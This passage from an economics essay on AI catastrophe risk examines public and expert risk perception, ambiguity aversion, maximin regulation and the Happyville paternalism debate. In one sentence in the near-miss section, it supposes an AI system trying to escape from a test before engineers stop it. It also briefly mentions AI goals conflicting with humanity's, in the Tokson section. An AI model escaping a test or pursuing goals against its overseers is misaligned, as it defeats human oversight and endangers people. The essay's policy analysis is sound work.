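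AI catastrophe has nearly all of these features. Yet in the October Ipsos poll, fewer Americans saw a high risk of extinction than of hacking, job losses or greater inequality. Dread may therefore affect how much people want regulation more than how likely they think a disaster is. Slovic found that people wanted stricter regulation of the risks they dreaded most. The experts who seemed sober about nuclear power judged its risk by annual deaths, but AI experts can't use that method for a catastrophe that has never happened.

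Stories also affect beliefs about AI catastrophe. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang review psychological research that might apply to AI. People judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, so someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may rate AI as more dangerous. Repetition also makes statements more believable, even when they contradict what people already know.

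These habits could make people too optimistic just as easily. People may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can remember one, and they may come to believe a company that keeps repeating that its products are safe. Davies and Roy-Stang did not test any of this on beliefs about AI catastrophe, so it remains unknown whether those beliefs are too pessimistic, too optimistic or about right overall.

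Near misses may be the closest people get to experiencing an AI catastrophe, and people can interpret them in opposite ways. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied reactions to hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became more relaxed about the next hazard, whereas people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. If an AI system tried to escape from a test and engineers stopped it, the developer could describe this as proof that its safeguards work and a critic could describe it as a warning, without either getting the facts wrong.

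People also take beliefs from their group. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 1,540 Americans. Those who knew more science and handled numbers better disagreed more with each other about climate change, along the lines of their cultural values. Kahan's explanation is that a person's view of the climate has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so clever people use their skills to defend what their group believes.

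The same incentives exist for AI, since one person's view won't prevent a catastrophe either. But the issue doesn't seem to have split people this way so far. Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology made no difference to how strongly people preferred safety to innovation. Kahan's value groups are not quite the same as left and right, so this isn't a complete test, but it suggests that regulators can still discuss the danger before people treat their views on it as a sign of political identity.

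People rely heavily on trust when they lack knowledge of a risk. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked students about 25 hazards. When students knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it saw less risk and more benefit, but trust made no clear difference for hazards they knew a lot about. Hardly anyone can check a safety test of an advanced AI system, so much of the apparent disagreement about AI may be disagreement about whom to believe.

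### When experts give different numbers

Even someone who trusts every expert equally has to combine their estimates. In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked several hundred people to compare two places to live. For one place, the risk of disease from pollution was known. For the other, two studies gave different estimates of that risk. The experimenters looked for the known risk that people considered as bad as the conflicting estimates. People did not simply average the two estimates, and they generally considered the uncertain place worse when the studies disagreed more.

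*Alarmist Decisions with Divergent Risk Information* (Viscusi, 1997) found that when government and industry gave different estimates of a risk, people gave too much weight to the higher one. If a regulator publishes its own low estimate next to a critic's high one, the public might therefore give too much weight to the critic's.

Whether this bias changes the decision depends on the experts' estimates. In the running example, release stops being worthwhile at a 2% risk. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the plain average is 5.5%. Anyone who gives the higher estimate more than 11% of the weight will want to block the release, so bias makes no difference to the decision. But if the experts say 1% and 2.5%, the plain average is 1.75% and release goes ahead, while someone who gives the higher estimate three quarters of the weight gets 2.1% and blocks it.

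It is difficult to tell whether Viscusi's participants believed the higher estimate or just disliked not knowing which estimate was right, because either would lead them to choose the same place to live.

### Judging AI by what people find difficult

People have plenty of experience with chatbots, but they may draw the wrong lessons from it. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how many people solved it.

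Participants then predicted how ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and earned money for accuracy. They expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find hard. This effect was about half as strong as for predictions about a person, but it should have been zero. They lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

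Feedback was of limited help in another experiment, where participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a human or an AI and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The best policy was to use humans for the tasks that people find easy and AI for the rest. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", 15% did. Participants had the repeated outcomes, prompt feedback and personal stakes that people have with inflation, but many still chose badly because they started with a poor theory of what the AI was.

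Dreyfuss and Raux found the same effect outside the laboratory when they showed parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some answers were related to the question, such as where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were unrelated, such as a recommendation for baby food. Although both kinds were equally useless, the unrelated answers reduced parents' belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more. Only 39% of the parents who saw unrelated answers then chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw related ones.

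None of this research measured beliefs about catastrophe, but people may misjudge that risk by generalizing from what they see AI do. Someone who watches a chatbot make a mistake no child would make may wrongly conclude that such a machine could never threaten humanity, even though a system that fails at spelling can still be good at hacking. Someone who sees AI solve a problem that defeats most professors may make the opposite mistake and assume that it can do everything else equally well. Daily use of AI might therefore move the public's 10% estimate in either direction without making it more accurate.

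### Where developers' optimism comes from

Developers know far more about their systems than the public does, which is a good reason to take their estimates of catastrophic risk seriously. There are also reasons to expect those estimates to be too low, even if every developer is honest.

People's beliefs about AI risk can affect where they choose to work. Suppose that half of all AI engineers put the risk at 0.1% and half at 10%, and that the pessimists are only a quarter as likely to take a job with a developer. Four out of five of the developer's engineers will then put the risk at 0.1%, although they have seen no evidence that the pessimists lack. Selection can also favor pessimists. The safety researchers Field studied came mostly from a fellowship that attracts worried people, and some pessimists, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, join a developer to make its systems safer.

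Once people have a job, they have a motive to think well of it. *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (Akerlof and Dickens, 1982) models workers in a dangerous industry who, to avoid feeling afraid every day, persuade themselves that the job is safe and then fail to buy protective equipment when it becomes available.

This sort of bias can set in early. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Everyone read the same evidence. When participants knew which side they were on before they read it, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. Knowing their side first seems to have changed how they interpreted the evidence, and AI developers nearly always know their side before they read a safety test.

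Having money at stake doesn't necessarily make people's beliefs about AI catastrophe more accurate. Halperin said in the Mercatus Center interview that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that AI will soon transform the economy. They will learn from their sales if they are wrong about demand for their products, but not if they are wrong about extinction. A developer could therefore become very good at predicting its revenue without getting any better at predicting disaster.

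Competition adds another problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose the true risk from a type of system is 4%, which is too high to justify release on the running example's numbers. Every developer estimates the risk honestly, but each has a 10% chance of mistakenly putting it below 2%. If only one company can build the system, the chance of a release is 10%. With five companies it is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%, because a single mistake is enough. The first company to release will usually be the one with the lowest estimate, so a regulator should be suspicious of that estimate even if developers are unbiased on average.

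However, a release doesn't always show that a developer is optimistic. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across nearly all tasks. When the market is large enough, the companies race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company in that position could agree with the public about the danger and still keep racing.

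### How different are economic forecasts about AI?

So far the comparison has been with inflation, which is one of the easiest economic quantities to learn about. AI's effect on the economy is a fairer test because it is economic but largely unprecedented. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts collected between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent prediction records, and 401 members of the public.

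The table compares their median forecasts of US economic growth with earlier forecasts of extinction. In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues asked superforecasters and AI specialists for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

| Forecast | Lowest group | Highest group | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% (public) | 2.5% (all others) | 1.04 |
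| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% (economists and superforecasters) | 3.0% (AI experts) | 1.2 |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% (economists) | 5.3% (AI experts) | 1.5 |
| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI specialists) | 8 |

The groups disagree more on questions with less precedent. The ratio exaggerates the last gap, which is only 2.6 percentage points, because both probabilities are small. But a regulator could easily make opposite decisions depending on which of the two figures they used, whereas hardly any policy depends on whether growth is 2.4% or 2.5%.

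The agreement about growth may also be less impressive than it looks. Participants saw a chart of past growth while they made their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some stayed too close to it. The economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, including 14% for rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Yet their median growth forecast was 2.5%, almost the same as growth in the previous five years. They mentioned electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. The comparison may well be right, but nobody will know for years. Growth forecasts for 2049 can't be checked today any more than forecasts of extinction can, though growth forecasters can at least start from past data.

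The economists were less certain about growth when they imagined rapid progress. The middle 80% of their pooled forecasts for growth up to 2030 ran from 0.7% to 4.6% in general and from 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy accounted for 16.1% of the total variation in forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how capable AI would become accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. If beliefs about catastrophe are similar, two people could watch the same demonstration of a new system, agree about its abilities and still disagree as much as before about the danger.

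The public and the economists expected nearly the same growth but disagreed on policy, and 57.1% of the public wanted the government to guarantee everyone a job, compared with 13.7% of the economists.

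## Ambiguity aversion: caution when probabilities are unknown

People who agree on a forecast may still disagree about policy because they feel differently about uncertainty. In the running example, someone might accept the regulator's 1% estimate and still want to block the release, because 1% is only a guess. This is ambiguity aversion, an attitude to unknown odds rather than a belief about the danger.

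The standard illustration of ambiguity aversion comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes it with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. You choose an urn and a colour, and win $100 if you draw that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they strictly prefer the urn with the known mixture.

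No single probability can explain this. If people avoid betting on red from the unknown urn because they think it holds fewer than 50 red balls, they must think it holds more than 50 black ones. They should then be keen to bet on black from that urn, but they aren't. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and argued that many reasonable people have no wish to change it.

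### Three models

The simplest model is maxmin expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. A person has a set C of probabilities that they take seriously, and judges each option by its worst expected result:

V = the minimum, over all p in C, of expected utility under p

If C runs from the developer's 0.1% to the public's 10%, the person values release at −4 and blocks it. If C stops at the regulator's 1%, the person values release at 0.5 and allows it. Only the highest probability in C affects the decision, so a person who finds 10% barely credible acts exactly like one who is sure of it.

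This makes it hard to tell what a wide set means. As Klibanoff and colleagues point out, two people may have different sets because they have different information or because one of them is more cautious. The alternative that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose keeps information and caution apart:

V = μ₁φ(U₁) + μ₂φ(U₂) + …

Here U₁ is the expected utility of an option if the first estimate is right, and μ₁ is the weight the person gives that estimate. The function φ represents their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, they average the estimates using these weights. If it bends downwards, bad scenarios count for more than their weight. One convenient form is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a higher α means more ambiguity aversion. As α grows without limit, the person's behaviour approaches the maxmin rule.

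Suppose someone thinks the developer's estimate of 0.1% has a 10 in 11 chance of being right and the public's estimate of 10% has a 1 in 11 chance. Their average estimate is 1%, so without ambiguity aversion they would release the system without the safeguard, as the regulator would. If α is 0.5, they would consider releasing without the safeguard as bad as a certain loss of 0.43, and releasing with it as good as a certain gain of 0.27. They would choose the safeguard at any α between about 0.06 and 0.98, and block the release at higher values. Ambiguity aversion can therefore justify releasing with the safeguard, a compromise that none of the three parties' expected values supported.

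Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, start from a single best guess, q, that the person doesn't fully trust. The person considers every other probability p as well, but takes it less seriously the further it is from q. In multiplier preferences, the version that Strzalecki analyses, this gives

V = the minimum, over all p, of [expected utility under p + θ × R(p, q)]

R is the relative entropy, a measure of how far p is from q. With two outcomes, it equals p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). θ measures trust in the best guess. A very high θ penalises any departure from q so heavily that the person simply maximises expected utility, while a low θ means that they worry about probabilities far from q. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, describes the minimisation as an "evil alter ego" who picks the probabilities but faces a penalty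 for distorting them.

### How a 1% estimate comes to act like 11%

In the running example, release gives 1 if all goes well and 1 − 50 = −49 if there is a catastrophe. The alter ego's best choice of p has a simple form, in which the loss L raises the odds of catastrophe:

p / (1 − p) = [q / (1 − q)] × e^(L/θ)

Take a person whose best guess is the regulator's 1% and whose θ is 20. The odds start at 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. Since L/θ is 50/20 = 2.5, they rise by a factor of e^2.5, about 12.2, to 0.123. That corresponds to a probability of 11%. The value of release is

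1 − 20 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × 12.2) = −1.12

so the person blocks it. The safeguard improves the value to −0.39, which still isn't enough. The public, with its 10% estimate, also ranks blocking first, release with the safeguard second and release without it last. The two differ only in how strongly they feel. A safeguard costing 0.3 would have to remove 68% of the risk to satisfy the ambiguity-averse person, compared with 86% for the public.

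| Trust in the 1% estimate (θ) | Distorted probability | Value of release |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 0.35 |
| 39 | 3.5% | About 0 |
| 20 | 11% | −1.12 |
| 10 | 60% | −8.06 |

The value is higher than the −4.5 a plain 11% estimate would give because the person doesn't believe the 11%. Hansen and Sargent warn that worst-case probabilities are not meant as confident beliefs and that they depend on the decision at hand. If the possible loss were 5 instead of 50, the same person would distort 1% only to 1.3%, and if it were 500, to almost 100%. This person could be calm about chatbots giving bad advice and immovable about extinction, without having an unusual opinion about either.

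The value 20 is only meaningful relative to the units of the benefits and harms, since θ is in the same units and must double if every payoff doubles. One way to judge whether a value of θ is reasonable is to check whether experience would already have shown the feared probability to be wrong. *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) does this using "detection error probabilities", the chance that a statistician with the available data would pick the wrong model.

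Suppose a statistician has to decide whether the risk of catastrophe per release is 1% or 11%, and chooses 11% only if a catastrophe happens. If the two are equally likely at the start, the statistician will be wrong 45% of the time after watching one release, hardly better than a coin toss. After 20 comparable releases, the error rate would still be 14%. With so little data about advanced AI, a regulator can't really dismiss a θ of 20 as paranoid.

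### Telling a belief from an attitude

The difference matters to a regulator deciding whether to accept or correct the public's view. If people think the risk is 10% and the evidence points to 1%, the regulator can show them the evidence. If their best guess is already 1% but they want extra caution because the odds are uncertain, they have made no factual mistake to correct. Governments don't usually tell people they are wrong to buy insurance, and a dislike of unknown odds may deserve similar respect.

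A regulator can't tell from opposition to a release which of these it is facing. Strzalecki shows that someone with multiplier preferences who chooses only among options with unknown odds makes the same choices as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who is more averse to risk. To measure θ, an experimenter also needs choices with known odds. In Ellsberg's setting, the experimenter can ask for the smallest sure payment a person would accept instead of a bet on each urn. The difference between the two amounts measures the person's ambiguity aversion.

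A regulator could adapt this by asking people for their best guess of the risk, then whether they would allow the same release if everyone knew the risk was 1%.

| Reason for opposing release | Best guess | Allow it at a known 1%? | What could change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High estimate of the danger | 10% | Yes | Evidence that the risk is lower |
| Dislike of unknown odds | 1% | Yes | Evidence that the risk really is 1% |
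| Greater weight on the harm | 1% | No | A smaller possible harm or a larger benefit |

The person with a θ of 20 considers the release as bad as one with a known risk of 4.2%. So would someone who thought the risk was 4.2% and fully trusted that estimate. Knowing each person's best guess of the risk is essential to telling them apart. The pollution study by Viscusi, Magat and Huber could not distinguish between such people.

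People might also report their worst fear when asked for a best guess. Bets would help, but they have to be about something less final than human extinction, such as whether AI will cause a certain kind of serious accident within a year. Suppose the regulator thinks the chance is 5%. It could offer people a choice between $100 if the accident happens and a lottery ticket with a 5% chance of $100. It could then offer a choice between $100 if the accident *doesn't* happen and a ticket with a 95% chance of $100. Someone who thinks the accident has a 10% chance should take the bet in the first case and the ticket in the second. Someone who agrees with the 5% but dislikes ambiguity should take the ticket both times. But some people may refuse to profit from an accident, and people's views on accidents may not carry over to extinction.

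Economists have trouble separating investors' beliefs from their attitudes to uncertainty, because market prices reflect both. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, reinterpret what looks like investors' aversion to risk as doubt about whether their model of the economy is right. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* covers research that uses surveys of professional forecasters to estimate how much of the price of risk comes from distorted beliefs. Regulators of AI would probably need surveys too, because the public's policy demands also combine beliefs with attitudes.

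### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Respecting ambiguity aversion is easier to justify if it isn't a mistake. The case against it starts with Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice include the sure-thing principle. This principle requires people to ignore any event in which their options give the same result. For example, if two policies would do equally well in a recession, the choice between them should depend only on what happens if there is no recession.

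Another of Ellsberg's urns shows what can go wrong when people break this rule. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Bet 1 wins on red or yellow, and bet 2 wins on black or yellow. Bet 2 has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, while bet 1's chance could be anywhere from one third to one. Someone who follows the maxmin rule chooses bet 2.

Now somebody draws a ball and tells this person only whether it is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, bet 1 wins if the ball is red and bet 2 wins if it is black. The chance of red is then between one third and one, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds, so the person now prefers bet 1. Their preferences are dynamically inconsistent, because they chose bet 2 even though neither possible answer would leave them preferring it. A person who foresaw this change in preference might pay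 not to hear the answer.

In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept this aversion to information or a sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, and that most economists would consider either absurd. The bettor could stay consistent by sticking to bet 2, for example, but only by giving weight to a yellow ball they know was not drawn. A regulator with the same preferences might announce a release rule before a safety test, then abandon it after a result that everyone had foreseen. Developers who had spent money to meet the rule could reasonably complain.

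Defenders of ambiguity aversion have two main replies. The first is that the inconsistency is avoidable. Economists have identified sets of probabilities for which the maxmin model gives consistent plans, as long as the order in which information arrives is fixed in advance. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, show that their decision rules are "dynamically consistent in a useful sense". This reply would suit a regulator that published its schedule of tests and kept to it, but would help less if new research arrived unexpectedly, as it often does with AI.

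The other reply is that Savage's approach doesn't tell people where to get their probabilities. If experts give estimates ranging from 0.1% to 10%, picking 1% and acting with full confidence in it may be consistent, but it isn't obviously reasonable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009), crediting Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with exposing a real weakness in standard theory, which doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable.

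According to *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024), Savage thought an axiom was rational for people if they wanted to follow it after thinking it over. Ellsberg accepted that standard but argued that many thoughtful people would still break the sure-thing principle. A regulator could apply this test by showing a small group of citizens how ambiguity aversion leads to reversals, then asking whether they still wanted extra caution. If they did, it would be hard to call their view an error that needs correcting.

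### What ambiguity does to the value of safety

Jones based his spending calculation on the value of a statistical life. In *The Value of a Statistical Life under Ambiguity Aversion*, Nicolas Treich (2010) found that ambiguity usually raises this value, for the same reason that a higher risk of death would. The more likely you are to die, the less you lose by spending your money now, because you may not live to enjoy it later. But he found that the effect is usually modest in rich countries.

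In the simplest case, where money is useless after death, the value of a statistical life is proportional to 1/(1 − p). If ambiguity aversion makes someone act as if p were 11% instead of 1%, the value rises by a factor of 0.99/0.89, which would raise Jones's figure from $10 million to about $11.1 million.

Ambiguity aversion changes the decision in the running example, despite Treich's result, because the two policies reduce risk differently. Treich's result concerns a fixed reduction, such as one death in every 100,000 people, which is about as valuable whichever estimate is right. The safeguard halves the risk, so it removes far more if the public's 10% estimate is right than if the developer's 0.1% is. The safeguard is worth 1.0 to the person with an α of 0.5, who averages those two estimates to 1%, but only 0.25 to a regulator with the same average and no ambiguity aversion. Spending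 in Jones's model also removes a share of the risk, so ambiguity aversion could raise his answer considerably even if the value of a life hardly changed.

### Regulating for the worst case

Some legal scholars want regulators to be cautious when probabilities are unknown, whether or not the public is. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that regulators should use maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, when a new technology carries a real but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe. He was responding to the computer scientists who write the blog *AI Snake Oil*, who thought estimates of extinction risk were too speculative to justify restrictions. Tokson replies that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, and that waiting for them could mean acting too late.

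He also thinks that AI risk is easier to estimate than his opponents claim. Like Growiec and Prettner, he breaks the risk into steps: AI surpasses humans, its goals conflict with ours, and we die out as a result. Each step has partial precedents, such as software that was meant to sort data quickly but deleted it all, or native animals wiped out by invasive species. But if the probability of each step could reasonably be anything from 10% to 50%, their product could be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%. That range includes the estimates of the developer, the regulator and the public, so the method doesn't resolve their disagreement.

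Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, is more guarded. In *Maximin* (2020) he argues that the rule would usually make people worse off, but that it may make sense when regulators can't assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. Even then he hesitates if avoiding the worst case would be very expensive or would mean giving up enormous gains. That condition is awkward for AI because its supporters expect such gains. Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if its uncertain damage to innovation outweighed the uncertain harms of AI, but a regulator that makes this comparison is no longer looking only at the worst case.

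Blocking a release also involves ambiguity, because nobody knows the chance that the delayed system would have cured a deadly disease, or that a foreign rival would release something similar. Suppose that, in the running example, a rival would launch an equally dangerous system only if the regulator blocked the release. At the public's estimate of 10%, blocking would then be worth −5, because the country would face an expected harm of 5 and get none of the benefit. Releasing at home would be worth −4, or −1.8 with the safeguard, so the maximin choice would change from blocking the release to allowing it with the safeguard. This would give the developer a strong incentive to tell the regulator that such a rival exists, even if none does.

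Anyone who can add a scenario to the list can control a maximin decision. A critic who persuades the regulator to consider a 50% risk lowers the worst-case value of release from −4 to −24. Hansen and Sargent make the related complaint that considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that perform poorly in more normal conditions.

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They combined published assumptions about the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They found the best policy for each model and tested each of these policies in all the other models. They then chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does in a model than that model's best policy.

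The chosen policy eliminated net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that maximised average welfare, with every model weighted equally, reached net zero nearly 30 years later. The caution came largely from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret on average as emitting that much too little, and 15 times as much in the worst case. Minimising average regret gave almost the same policy until 2050, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the worst scenario.

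The regret rule also allows compromise more often than maximin does. In the running example, if estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the maximum regret is 4 from releasing, 1.8 from releasing with the safeguard and 0.95 from blocking, so the regulator should block. If the highest credible estimate were 5%, releasing with the safeguard would have the smallest maximum regret, at 0.55. The answer still depends on the range, and Rennels and colleagues drew their range from decades of published climate models, which AI lacks.

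### The dismal theorem

If a regulator calculates expected values over all scenarios instead of focusing on the worst case, the worst cases may still determine the result. Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a version of this, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

In the running example, suppose a loss of 50 has a probability of 1%, a loss of 100 has 0.5%, a loss of 200 has 0.25%, and so on without end. Each step doubles the loss and halves the probability, so each adds 0.5 to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. If each step instead divided the probability by four, the steps would add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, for a total of 1. Statisticians say the first distribution has a fatter tail.

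Weitzman argued that people who have to learn about a danger from limited data should end up with a fat-tailed probability distribution, because they can't rule out extreme possibilities. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get poorer. Together, these imply that society should give up almost everything it has now to have slightly more in the worst future. Multiplier preferences make the problem worse, because Hansen and Sargent's formula works only if the average of e^(loss/θ) is finite. With a θ of 20, that average is infinite even for the thinner of the two tails above.

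William Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, argued that Weitzman's theorem holds only when tails are very fat and risk aversion is very strong. Robert Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, pointed out that the infinite result disappears if there is any upper limit on how valuable an extra dollar can be. Weitzman accepted that some limit was realistic but worried that the answer would then depend heavily on where economists set it.

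The theorem concerns the value of having more to consume after a catastrophe, so it could apply to an AI-caused collapse that left survivors in extreme poverty. It fits extinction less well, because nobody would be left to use the extra savings. Preventing extinction could still be worth a great deal, but if only people alive today count, Jones's method caps that value at roughly $10 million per person.

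## Following the public's estimate or the regulator's own

Economists debated whose probability estimate should count in safety decisions long before anyone regulated AI. Much of the debate concerns an imaginary town called Happyville, where the public's estimate is assumed to be wrong. That assumption makes Happyville a useful starting point, although nobody can assume the same about the public's estimate of AI risk.

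### Trouble in Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) asks readers to imagine being director of environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. The drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident believes may be causing the town's high cancer rate, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world, including several who work for an anti-cancer campaign group, have tested the substance at much higher doses and found no sign that it causes cancer. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust all officials and are still frightened.

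Portney asked what the yearly benefits of removing the substance would be. Economists usually measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, which gives $1 million. The answer is zero if it is based on the tests. He then changed the story so that a company had caused the contamination and was facing a lawsuit. He asked whether readers who had answered $1 million would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages for a substance that the best scientists couldn't show to be harmful.

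The lawsuit is closer to the AI case. In the first version, the residents all agree and are spending their own money, so the director could indulge them without hurting anyone else. But a regulator that requires a safeguard makes the developer pay for it, and one that blocks a release also keeps the product from people who want it.

### Why a paternalist might pay for the clean-up

Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, compare two kinds of director. Both want the residents to be as well off as possible, but a populist calculates welfare using the residents' beliefs, while a paternalist uses the director's own. The populist will pay for a clean-up if it costs less than $1 million a year. Salanié and Treich find that the paternalist may pay for one too, because the director has to consider how residents respond to regulation.

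People who distrust tap water use less of it. They buy bottled water or go without, and either choice leaves them worse off even if the tap water is perfectly safe. A simple version of the argument, with invented numbers added to Portney's, shows how much this can matter.

Suppose a resident values the first unit of tap water each year at $25 and each further unit at 20 cents less than the one before. A resident who trusted the water would use 125 units. But the residents think every unit does them $10 worth of harm, so they each stop at 75, because one more unit would be worth only $10 to them.

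If a clean-up removed the residents' fear completely, each resident would expect to gain in two ways. The 75 units they already use would no longer harm them, which they value at $750. They would also use another 50 units, worth $5 each on average, which adds $250. Each resident is therefore willing to pay $1,000 for the clean-up.

The paternalist thinks the $750 is imaginary, because the water was never harmful. The $250 is real even on the paternalist's beliefs, because the residents are giving up safe water they would like to use. A paternalist should therefore pay for any clean-up that costs less than $250,000 a year.

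The more people avoid the water, the closer the two directors come to agreeing. If the residents were still willing to pay $1,000 each, the paternalist would count just $53 of that as a real benefit if they had cut their use of tap water by only 10%, and all of it if they had stopped using tap water altogether.

The clean-up also has to reassure residents, or the paternalist would have no reason to pay for it. It doesn't have to remove all of their fear, because they will first resume the uses they value most. If it removed half, each resident would use 25 more units, worth $187.50.

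Real people behave like this. Graff Zivin, Neidell and Schlenker, in *Water Quality Violations and Avoidance Behavior*, compared bottled water sales at an American grocery chain with official records of drinking-water violations. Sales rose by 22% after violations involving microorganisms and 17% after those involving chemicals and elements. The researchers estimated that this avoidance cost roughly $60 million nationwide in 2005, and thought that was probably a significant underestimate. These shoppers were reacting to genuine violations. Lavaine, in *Risk of pollution and the cost of misinformation*, studies a case closer to Happyville, in which Mexican households bought bottled water after waste plants opened.

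### The same calculation for an AI safeguard

In the running example, the populist uses the public's estimate of 10% and blocks the release. The paternalist uses the regulator's estimate of 1% and allows it, then has to decide whether to require the safeguard, which costs 0.3 but is worth only 0.25. The paternalist should require it if it would also reassure people enough to bring back use worth more than 0.05.

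That is 5% of the whole benefit of the release, and users' fear might remove much less. In Opinium's poll, almost one in four Britons had cut back on AI or given it up. Suppose that all the benefit goes to users, that a quarter of them use the system 20% less out of fear, and that each additional use is worth steadily less to them, as with the water. They give up their least valuable uses first, so each of them loses only 4% of the benefit, and the total loss is 0.01. That quarter of users would have to cut back by about 45% for the loss to reach 0.05, and the safeguard would then have to restore all of it.

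The comparison has a more basic problem. People who drink bottled water believe it protects them, but giving up chatbots doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. The Britons who cut back may have been protesting, or worrying about something else AI might do to them, so a safeguard against catastrophe wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

Pessimists can act politically by voting, campaigning, going to court or trying to stop the building of a data centre. A paternalist could count the effects of this the same way as lost use. Suppose releasing the system without the safeguard might provoke a backlash that ends in a ban, which would reduce the release's value to zero. The regulator estimates that, if there is no ban, the release is worth 0.5 without the safeguard and 0.45 with it. If the safeguard removed any chance of a ban, it would be worth requiring whenever that chance was above 10%.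 If it only lowered the chance from 20% to 15%, it wouldn't be worth requiring, because the expected value would be 0.4 without it and about 0.38 with it.

I doubt that regulators should rely on this argument much, even where the numbers support it. 

Making concessions to threats gives the most influence to whoever can make the most credible one. A regulator who concedes to one side's threats will find it hard to ignore the other's, such as a developer's threat to move abroad. The safeguard might not even satisfy the pessimists, since someone who puts the risk at 10% still values the release at −1.8 with the safeguard in place. And a ban that voters demand is a democratic decision, which a regulator should hesitate to treat as a harm to avoid.

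### When people underestimate the danger

The paternalist's argument can apply whether people are too pessimistic or too optimistic. In an earlier paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* (2002), Salanié and Treich found that in many situations the best policy depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, in either direction.

To see why, suppose that each unit in the water example now does $5 of real harm, and that a treatment would halve both the real harm and the harm people believe each unit does.

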